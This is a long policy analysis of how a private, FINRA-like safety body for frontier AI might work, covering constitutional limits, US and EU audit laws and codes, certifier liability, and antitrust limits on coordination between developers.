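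In June 2025, the Supreme Court told the New Orleans court and one of the others to reconsider their rulings, because the Court had approved the government's use of a private company to help run a telephone subsidy in a separate case. The Authority's enforcement powers were therefore in doubt again. The issue matters to FINRA because the SEC also reviews most of FINRA's disciplinary decisions only after they are made.

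Another constitutional objection would remain even if the SEC supervised FINRA closely. The Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, and the Senate to confirm the most senior. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA's staff enforce federal law without such appointments, and that an AI version would be unconstitutional for the same reason. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that has made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

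The law article *Between Contract and Command* (2026) argues that critics of FINRA overlook the contracts between it and its members. This argument is strong for a body that companies can freely refuse to join, but less convincing for FINRA, because its members would have to give up their business to avoid the contract.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could largely avoid these objections if it remained private and voluntary, because its members would accept its decisions by contract and it would exercise no government power over anyone else. The objections would begin to matter if Congress required developers to join or to obtain its certificate, but that requirement would also let the authority bind an unwilling company like Meta.

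### Blocking the release of a model

An order to hold back a model is less drastic than expulsion from an industry. Google would survive a two-month delay, and a court might accept a temporary block if the company could get a quick review. But a small developer with only one important model might run out of money in two months. It could argue, as Alpine did, that a victory would come too late to save it.

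If every block on a model's release had to wait for government review, the safety risk would be greater than in brokerage. Alpine's customers lost money during its appeal that the firm could in principle repay, but a developer that released its model's weights during an appeal could never recall them. The law therefore has to keep the model off the market during the review and limit how long the review can take.

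The private testers could report a serious danger to a federal agency, which could itself order a short delay. The official who signed the order would need to be properly appointed, and the company could challenge the order in court immediately. The Cato Institute recommends a similar arrangement, in which private bodies would handle research, standards and testing, but a decision to suspend or exclude a model would come from an agency or take effect only after a prompt agency review. It also wants Congress to set deadlines in advance and decide whether a company may release the model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

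Alternatively, Congress could require approval before release, as it does for new medicines. A model would then stay off the market until it passed, without anyone having to issue an order. This is safer if the testers are slow, but it gives them great power over companies that have done nothing wrong. The agency would still need the power to overrule the testers, and a company should be able to take its case to the agency if the testers miss their deadline.

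Cato warns that the more supervision an AI body needs to satisfy the courts, the slower it will become, until it loses the speed that made a private body attractive. This is a good reason to limit full government review to decisions that keep a product off the market. An agency does not have to approve every new test question before testers use it.

### The plan to put AI under the SEC

In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Developers would have set its standards with help from financial firms worried about AI-assisted hacking, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan left open how the regulator would be funded, what tests it would use and what the SEC would do, and the president had not yet reviewed it. The draft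 executive order for such a body later stalled.

The SEC has the most experience supervising private regulators, but other agencies do so too, despite Kahn's statement that no other agency has explicit authority for it. The FTC supervises the horse-racing authority, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the private organisation that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid.

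Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. He would instead make part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the supervisor. The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors, so it could punish a listed developer for misleading shareholders about a model's risks, but that is different from deciding whether the model is safe to release.

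Secrecy would be a new problem for any supervisor whose experience is in finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that FINRA's inspections have never produced information that was a national security asset. A body that tested every leading model before release would hold a list of the models' most dangerous abilities, and foreign spies would want that list.

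The president could probably control whichever agency Congress chose. Thomas points out that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore relies on the private body's board for independence. Only the board could remove its members, and it would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. FINRA's board similarly has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

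But Thomas would also require each new independent governor to win a majority among the industry governors. This would keep out people the companies distrust, including some who would be strict with them. If the industry could reject only one candidate for each vacancy, it would still have some protection against a hostile governor without controlling the appointment.

An executive order could not do all this. The Exchange Act lets the SEC supervise associations of brokers and dealers, but it does not require AI developers to join one. Thomas concludes that Congress would have to create or strengthen the supervising agency, make membership compulsory, give the rules legal force and allow rivals to cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Congress would also have to define a frontier developer. Thomas suggests starting with any company that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶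 operations, and letting the agency rather than the members change the threshold.

The statute could also provide funding. Thomas proposes a charge on companies that supply computing power, partly so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply much of that power and also build AI models, so the charge alone would not remove their influence. He also proposes a minimum charge fixed by law, which would help more.

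Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. CAISI would approve the agreement's standards, and federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met them. A developer that did not want government customers could still refuse to join.

Congress may not want another body like FINRA. In July 2026, a House subcommittee discussed a bill that would move FINRA's rule-making, inspections and enforcement into the SEC, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*. The same month, the administration was considering a body for AI modeled on FINRA.

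## Laws that rely on private certifiers and industry codes

FINRA has no competitors. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, instead proposes that governments license several private regulators and require each AI developer to buy oversight from one of its choice. California's newest AI laws and a bill in Congress contain parts of this idea.

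### How a market for regulation would work

The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private companies or non-profits to act as regulators if their methods seemed likely to achieve that target. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules, inspect the developer and penalise breaches. The government would supervise the regulators and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

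Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and cannot revise them quickly enough. A private regulator could afford good engineers, and it would profit from finding a cheaper or more accurate way to test a model. England and Wales already have a limited version of this system for lawyers, in which the Legal Services Board oversees several regulators and some law firms can choose between them.

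The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator takes eight weeks to review a model, a lenient one takes two, and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million. The strict regulator would have to charge $300 million less to make up for the delay, which is impossible if a review costs only a few million. Credit rating had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

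A private regulator might stay strict if it feared losing its licence. If leniency earns the regulator an extra $10 million a year and the licence is worth $50 million, the government needs at least a 20% chance each year of catching the regulator being lenient. The government also needs other regulators that can take on the regulator's clients. If it had licensed only two, and one of them oversaw most of the leading developers, officials would hesitate to revoke that one's licence.

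Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled such a market in *Both Eyes Open* (2023) and warn against the government rewarding a regulator only when it catches a developer behaving unsafely. Developers would learn how closely the regulator looks and behave just well enough to avoid being caught, so the regulator would gain little by inventing better tests. *Both Eyes Open* recommends rewarding every regulator except those that missed a danger they should have found. To learn what a regulator had missed, the government would have to recheck some of that regulator's work, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

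The government could also assign regulators at random. This would prevent developers from choosing a lenient one, but it would weaken the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. As a compromise, a developer could choose its regulator but be required to keep it for several years, so that it could not leave after one bad report.

Deciding what outcome to demand is harder. A government can count car crashes every month, but it cannot judge a regulator by the number of AI-enabled biological attacks. One attack would be a disaster, and several years without any might just be luck. The government would have to use an indirect measure, such as the share of staged attacks that a company's monitoring detects, and developers might learn to do well on that measure without becoming much safer.

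### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom approved two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. SB 813 had changed a great deal since its first version, especially in its rules on who pays when a certified model harms someone.

The March 2025 draft would have had the state's attorney general designate private certifiers. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have been a complete defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The certifier could at most have lost its designation.

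The committee also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of others would qualify.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to a weaker protection. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later rewrite removed this presumption as well.

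The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can hear that a developer passed an audit and still find the developer negligent. It could presumably also hear that the developer ignored an auditor's warning. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider a good private standard without giving anyone immunity.

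But the protection from lawsuits had been the strongest reason for a developer to volunteer. The enacted law does not require any company to hire one of the new certifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). It gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This stops a company from paying more for a favourable assessment, but the IVO still has a financial reason to keep the company as a client.

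The enacted law also does less to set standards than an earlier draft. Under that draft, from June 2026, a seven-member state commission would have written one set of standards for complying with the law and a second for going well beyond it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final version has no commission and no state safety standards. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. The first draft had also allowed the attorney general to revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law does not include this among its grounds for suspension.

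California will therefore approve private verifiers, but the law doesn't set outcomes for them to achieve or require anyone to hire them. BSA, a trade association of software companies, still objected, arguing that policymakers should first determine where independent verification is necessary. The law may still be useful to a shared safety body because the agency has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups will give rivals an official place to discuss how to check one another's claims.

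AB 1405 is stricter, but it regulates auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law must be on a state register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not audit systems they helped build, and they may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the access they received, which would help a reader tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. But the auditors deliver the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

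The state can remove an auditor who breaks these rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. The enacted law bars auditors from taking a job with the company only while the audit is under way, whereas an earlier draft would have barred them for 12 months afterwards. Unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an auditor could sign a favourable report and join the company days later.

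Neither law requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. An early version of California's 2025 law on frontier AI would have required one every year, but the final version did not. Business groups opposing AB 1405 called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and complained that the field had no common standards. A public register and criteria for good auditors partly address these objections, and may make it easier to pass a bill that requires audits.

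### Compulsory audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a bill requiring independent audits, in May 2026. As of July, the governor had signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, explain any material failures and assess the developer's internal controls. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency could read the full report, and the developer would have to publish a summary.

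An Illinois audit would mainly check whether a company had written a safety framework on the required subjects and followed it, so a company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would go further for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes two size classes of developer, based on the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

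Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would need a licensed IVO to continually assess whether their frameworks adequately reduced the risk of a catastrophe, according to BillTrack50. An IVO could therefore find a company's framework too weak even if the company had followed it fully.

The Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry, and could lose their licences if they stopped being independent. A company like Accenture, with its business ties to Anthropic, might struggle to qualify. Of the American plans, this one is closest to Hadfield and Clark's market, because the government would license the private overseers and the largest developers would have to hire one.

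The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January when the new Congress takes office. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Her party won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves her chances, but the president could veto the bill.

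| Law or bill | Must a frontier developer hire an outside checker? | Who approves the checker? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | The same agency registers auditors | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | The developer chooses an independent auditor | Passed by the legislature in May |
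| FRONTIER Act | Yes; the largest need continual assessment | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | In committee; author revising it |

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. It states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them.

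The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. About a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others could comment. Developers had no vote on the text, but they also had separate workshops with the drafters, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access. The experts published the final code in July 2025, a little over nine months after work began. FINRA's rule on restricted firms took more than three times as long.

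This is a form of co-regulation, although outside experts, not the companies, wrote the rules. The Commission judged the rules adequate and enforces the law behind them. If the code had been late or too weak, the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules, so developers that wanted a workable text had good reason to help the drafters.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

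A company that signs can use the code to show it is meeting its legal duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Companies that have not signed have to justify their own methods and can expect more questions. Signing does not give a company immunity, and Meta, which refused to sign, has the same duties under the Act as its rivals.

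The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

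The code requires much faster incident reporting than California's 15-day rule. Signatories must send a first report within two days if a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is weaker on acceptable risk, because each company still sets its own level, as under the Seoul commitments. Unlike those commitments, however, the code requires companies to explain their reasoning to the AI Office, which can investigate if the explanation is poor.

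The code also requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models, but a company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce. It should become harder to use as more evaluators enter the market, provided the AI Office checks how hard the company looked.

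### When a certifier fails

The European Union has long relied on private certifiers for medical devices, and one of them was involved in a notorious failure. The maker of a high-risk device must get it approved by a "notified body", which the maker chooses and pays. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the implants' design and PIP's quality control system.

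PIP then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland inspected the factory several times but announced its visits in advance, so the staff could hide the industrial silicone and the records of it. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison, but the company was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland.

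One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that the certifier would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Whether patients could claim damages was left to national law.

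Schmitt lost her case in Germany that year. But in 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted, in a health insurer's case about the same implants, that a certifier could in principle owe damages to patients if it neglected its duties. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. By then, more than a decade had passed since the fraud was discovered, and the women's chances of winning had depended heavily on where they sued.

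European law now requires notified bodies to make a surprise inspection at least once every five years. An AI auditor would need to inspect without warning more often, because a developer could give the auditor one version of a model and its customers another much more easily than PIP swapped silicone. The auditor could record a digital fingerprint of the files it tested, and later return unannounced to check that the files in use match it.

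American law is also unsettled. Courts often protect accountants from negligence claims by investors who were not their clients, because one careless audit could otherwise lead to almost unlimited claims. California's Supreme Court took this approach in 1992. Courts have been more sympathetic to people with physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the shoes had carried the magazine's seal of approval. Someone injured by a certified AI model might make a similar argument against the certifier, and SB 813 leaves open whether it would succeed.

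If certifiers faced no liability, victims of a bankrupt AI developer would at best be no worse off than the patients in the PIP case, and would probably be worse off. But if certifiers were liable for every accident, small non-profits such as METR would probably stop certifying. A legislature could make certifiers liable only for careless work, up to a fixed limit, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. The insurer would then have its own reason to ask whether the certifier made surprise visits.

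### What direct regulation leaves for a private body

Australia's November 2026 plan makes a public regulator responsible for enforcement. Frontier developers would have to secure their models during development and deployment, manage serious risks and publish their safety frameworks. They would also have to report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and adapt to new standards as the technology changes, according to Piper Alderman.

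The plan did not specify who would do the independent evaluations or how much access the evaluators would get. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical advice, but it may not have enough staff to examine every leading model. A shared safety body could supply a list of accredited evaluators. The regulator would need to keep the power to reject any of them and repeat their tests. Otherwise, it would depend on private certifiers as completely as the EU's device regulators once did.

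A private body could also write technical standards for the regulator to adopt. If several governments accepted the same standards, a developer could prepare its evidence once instead of separately for each country. OpenAI wants audits to be compatible across jurisdictions for this reason, although it opposes blanket protection from liability. The risk is that governments would come to rely on rules written by the companies they regulate. Australia could reduce that risk by approving each new version of a standard separately, rather than promising in advance to accept whatever the body decides.

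A private body might also collect reports of near misses. Australia's plan does not settle whether the regulator could use a company's incident report against it. A parliamentary committee and a government review of the Medicare portal intrusion both favoured some protection, or at least exploring it, and the government accepted the review's recommendations. Until the law is clear, developers may prefer to tell the regulator only what they must and share the rest with one another. This would work only if the regulator could not demand the private body's records.

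The Australian duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. But a developer with no Australian customers could lose control of an agent that then breaks into an Australian website, and the new regulator might have little power over that developer. A shared safety body could require its members to follow the same rules wherever they train and test their models.

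## What competition law allows rivals to agree

A contract that requires AI developers to wait for the same tests before releasing their products is also an agreement among competitors to delay those products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, has prohibited agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. A developer could therefore be taken to court for complying with the contract.

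### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when two or more companies agree. A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, and a rival that notices may decide to delay too. They risk breaking the law only if they agree to delay, but an unwritten agreement counts.

Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court has long read the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, as illegal *per se* (in themselves) because they almost always harm customers. Companies cannot defend such an agreement by showing that it did some good.

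Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, an approach called the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then try to show that it also helped competition, perhaps by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice between the two methods matters a great deal.

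The Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their loss. For example, if 20 million subscribers each paid $240 a year for AI and an illegal agreement reduced the value of a year's subscription by 5%, they would lose $240 million and could claim $720 million. Each company in the agreement would be liable for the full $720 million, and a company that paid could not make the others contribute. A small developer that signed would therefore take a much bigger risk for its size than Google would.

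### What the leading cases mean for a safety body

The most awkward precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another, so a customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without considering whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that companies could not defend an agreement on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable".

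Developers who argue that a race makes their models dangerous make much the same argument as the engineers. But the Court accepted that a professional rule can be lawful if it helps competition work, and it left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. A safety body would have a better chance if it could show that its rules gave customers reliable information about products they cannot assess themselves.

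*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a company that misused a safety standard. Hydrolevel, a small company, had developed a new device to shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer, who was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's committee on the subject, helped write an enquiry to the society about such devices. The committee's chairman replied in a way that cast doubt on the new device, and the manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. A safety body that borrows engineers from Google or OpenAI would run the same risk, so it should not let one of them interpret a rule alone.

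In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing them. A fire safety association was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the pipes, which lost by 394 votes to 390. Companies may generally lobby a government together, even for a law that hurts their rivals, and the steel producers claimed this protection because many local governments copied the association's code into law. The Court rejected this because the association was a private body whose voters had a financial interest in the result.

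In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a cooperative of about 100 office supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not illegal per se unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. A developer could probably compete without a safety body's badge if few customers recognised it. If banks and governments bought only certified models, a court would look much harder at an expulsion. This is inconvenient for a safety body, because expulsion deters breaches only when members have a lot to lose by it. The lack of a hearing did not decide the case, but a fair hearing would help a safety body prove that it had expelled a member for a breach rather than for being a troublesome competitor.

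### From shared tests to a common slowdown

If three developers shared their tests for whether a model can break into a power station's computers, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would probably find the exchange lawful. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC took a similar view of sharing cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their joint statement covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, costs or business plans.

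The bigger danger is that the engineers might discuss other things, such as the score of an unreleased model, from which a rival could learn how good the model is and perhaps when it will be ready. Developers should also not agree to run only the shared tests. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. A promise not to test more thoroughly than the others could lead to a similar case.

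An agreement not to release any model that fails a common test is riskier, because it keeps products off the market. A court would probably still use the rule of reason, as it usually does for product standards. The developers could argue that customers buy more confidently when every model has passed. The plaintiff could reply that publishing the results would inform customers just as well and let them choose a model that had failed. This reply is strong if only the buyer is at risk, but it doesn't address the risk to people who never bought the model and might die in an attack it made possible. However, *Professional Engineers* makes it hard for the developers to defend the agreement by citing those people's safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from antitrust experts, thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing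 safety against competition at all.

A narrow safety test would help the developers defend their agreement under competition law. Few honest customers want a model for its ability to design a pathogen, so customers would lose little if developers agreed not to release a model with that ability until it had safeguards. A test that blocked models for being too capable in general would deprive customers of the capability they pay for.

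The developers would also have to take care in how they treated outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), an association that included gas suppliers had refused its seal of approval to a new burner. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were arbitrary and that the suppliers would not provide gas for a burner without the seal. The Supreme Court held that these claims, if true, described a per se violation. Cloud companies that jointly refused computing power to uncertified developers might face the same claim.

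An agreement to slow development carries the most legal risk. If the leading developers promised one another to halve the computing power they use for training, they would directly limit what they produce. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

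The developers could reply that courts reserve per se treatment for agreements they have long experience with, and that no court has ruled on a pause in AI development. This might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. But the developers would then have to identify some benefit to competition, and the obvious benefit of a pause is safety. They could say that an AI disaster would destroy the market for everyone, though a judge might see this as the same argument the engineers made.

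A slowdown required by statute would be lawful, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. A conditional promise is harder to classify. According to Lawfare, one developer has indicated that it would halt its most lucrative work if competitors verifiably did the same. If the competitors then halted, a plaintiff could argue that they had accepted an offer. The FTC can act even if no competitor accepts the offer. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher whose chief executive had used an investor call to signal a truce in a price war to the company's only rival.

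The table lists some facts that would change a court's view of each agreement.

| Agreement | Safer if | Riskier if |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Independent staff handle the results, and any developer can obtain the methods | Developers exchange release dates, training budgets or the scores of unreleased models |
| Holding back models that fail a common test | The test is narrow and public in outline, outsiders run it, and a developer can appeal | Rivals decide who passes, or suppliers jointly refuse to deal with developers that have not signed |
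| Slowing development | A public authority orders the slowdown, or each company decides for itself | The leading companies set a common limit and punish anyone who exceeds it |

### Routes to legal protection

The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller points out in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety, which bring different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of these are better suited to tests than to a slowdown.

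The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits the antitrust liability of bodies that write voluntary standards. Courts must judge their standard-setting, including the use of a standard to test products, under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting work also owes only the plaintiff's actual loss rather than triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests, work by consensus and provide an appeal. An authority that admitted only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not meet these conditions. The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so they could still owe triple damages. A binding promise to hold back models that fail testing also may not count as a voluntary standard.

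A related law gives similar protection to companies that notify the government of a joint research project. That would suit three developers inventing a test together. The law does not cover a promise to limit their other research, so it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department replies with a business review letter, which states its present intentions but leaves the department free to change them. The letter does not stop customers or states from suing, though Mondaq notes that courts may find the agencies' guidance persuasive. These reviews often take months, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the department promised some answers within seven days. A letter covers only the plan the companies described, so a safety body that expected to revise its tests every quarter would need to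 include its procedure for revising them in the request.

General guidance would reach more companies. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Another Lawfare article proposes that the agencies reinstate and update such guidance, and make clear that the rule of reason applies to safety research done in good faith. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* reports that by 2025 Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination.

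Congress can grant an exemption that also stops private lawsuits. In 2015, for example, it granted one, originally for ten years, to companies that exchanged technical signs of cyberattacks. An exemption for AI could be equally narrow, but most of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed the idea. One warned that new technology might make a law outdated, and that guidance is easier to change.

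Another existing statute, the Defense Production Act, might cover more than testing. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under an approved voluntary agreement. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The policy writer Thomas wants the president to use the Act to sponsor an agreement among AI developers. It is debatable whether a slowdown in AI counts as national defence, and a president who wants faster development is unlikely to sponsor one.

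Public supervision can also make a body immune from competition law. In 1963 the Supreme Court let two brokers sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members, without explanation, to cut their telephone connections to the brokers. The SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 the Court ruled that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune, because the SEC had authority over them and had used it. An AI body supervised by a federal agency might therefore be immune when it held back a model, provided the agency could overrule it and actually reviewed such decisions.

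States can protect private companies from federal antitrust law too, but only if a state clearly intends to replace competition and its officials actively supervise what the companies do. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, failed this test in 2015. It had sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. A working group of AI engineers would not be immune just because California had convened it.

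### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Immunity from American antitrust law would not protect developers from EU law if their agreement affected European customers.

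In 2021 the Commission applied this rule to carmakers, fining BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. They and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission accepted that some of the companies' technical cooperation was lawful, including their work on a common standard for the fluid's quality. A common limit on how capable AI models may become would also limit technical development, although its purpose would be safety, whereas the carmakers held back cleaner technology.

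European law has a more explicit exception than American law. An agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than is indispensable and leaves substantial competition. Developers would have to prove all of this. They could probably prove it for a common test that improves models and leaves companies free to compete on everything else. Proving it for a slowdown among all the leading developers would be much harder, because a slowdown might leave little competition over how capable their models are.

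The European Commission's guidelines usually allow a technical standard if any company can help write it, the procedure is open, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. A voluntary test could meet these conditions, but a promise not to release models that fail it would break the condition that nobody has to follow the standard. European courts have also accepted some restrictive rules that serve a legitimate purpose, such as anti-doping rules in sport, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition.

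The EU's antitrust chief seems unlikely to encourage a slowdown. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that she thinks competition in AI reduces the risk.

### Amodei's proposal and the dispute of 2026

Amodei's plan, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress and, eventually, cooperation between countries. He saw that competition law might prevent the coordination among developers. He wrote that the government should mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions, and that it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to do so, as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

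A waiver limited to conversations would let the companies discuss a slowdown but might not let them agree to one. If an agency issued the waiver without an act of Congress, private plaintiffs could still sue.

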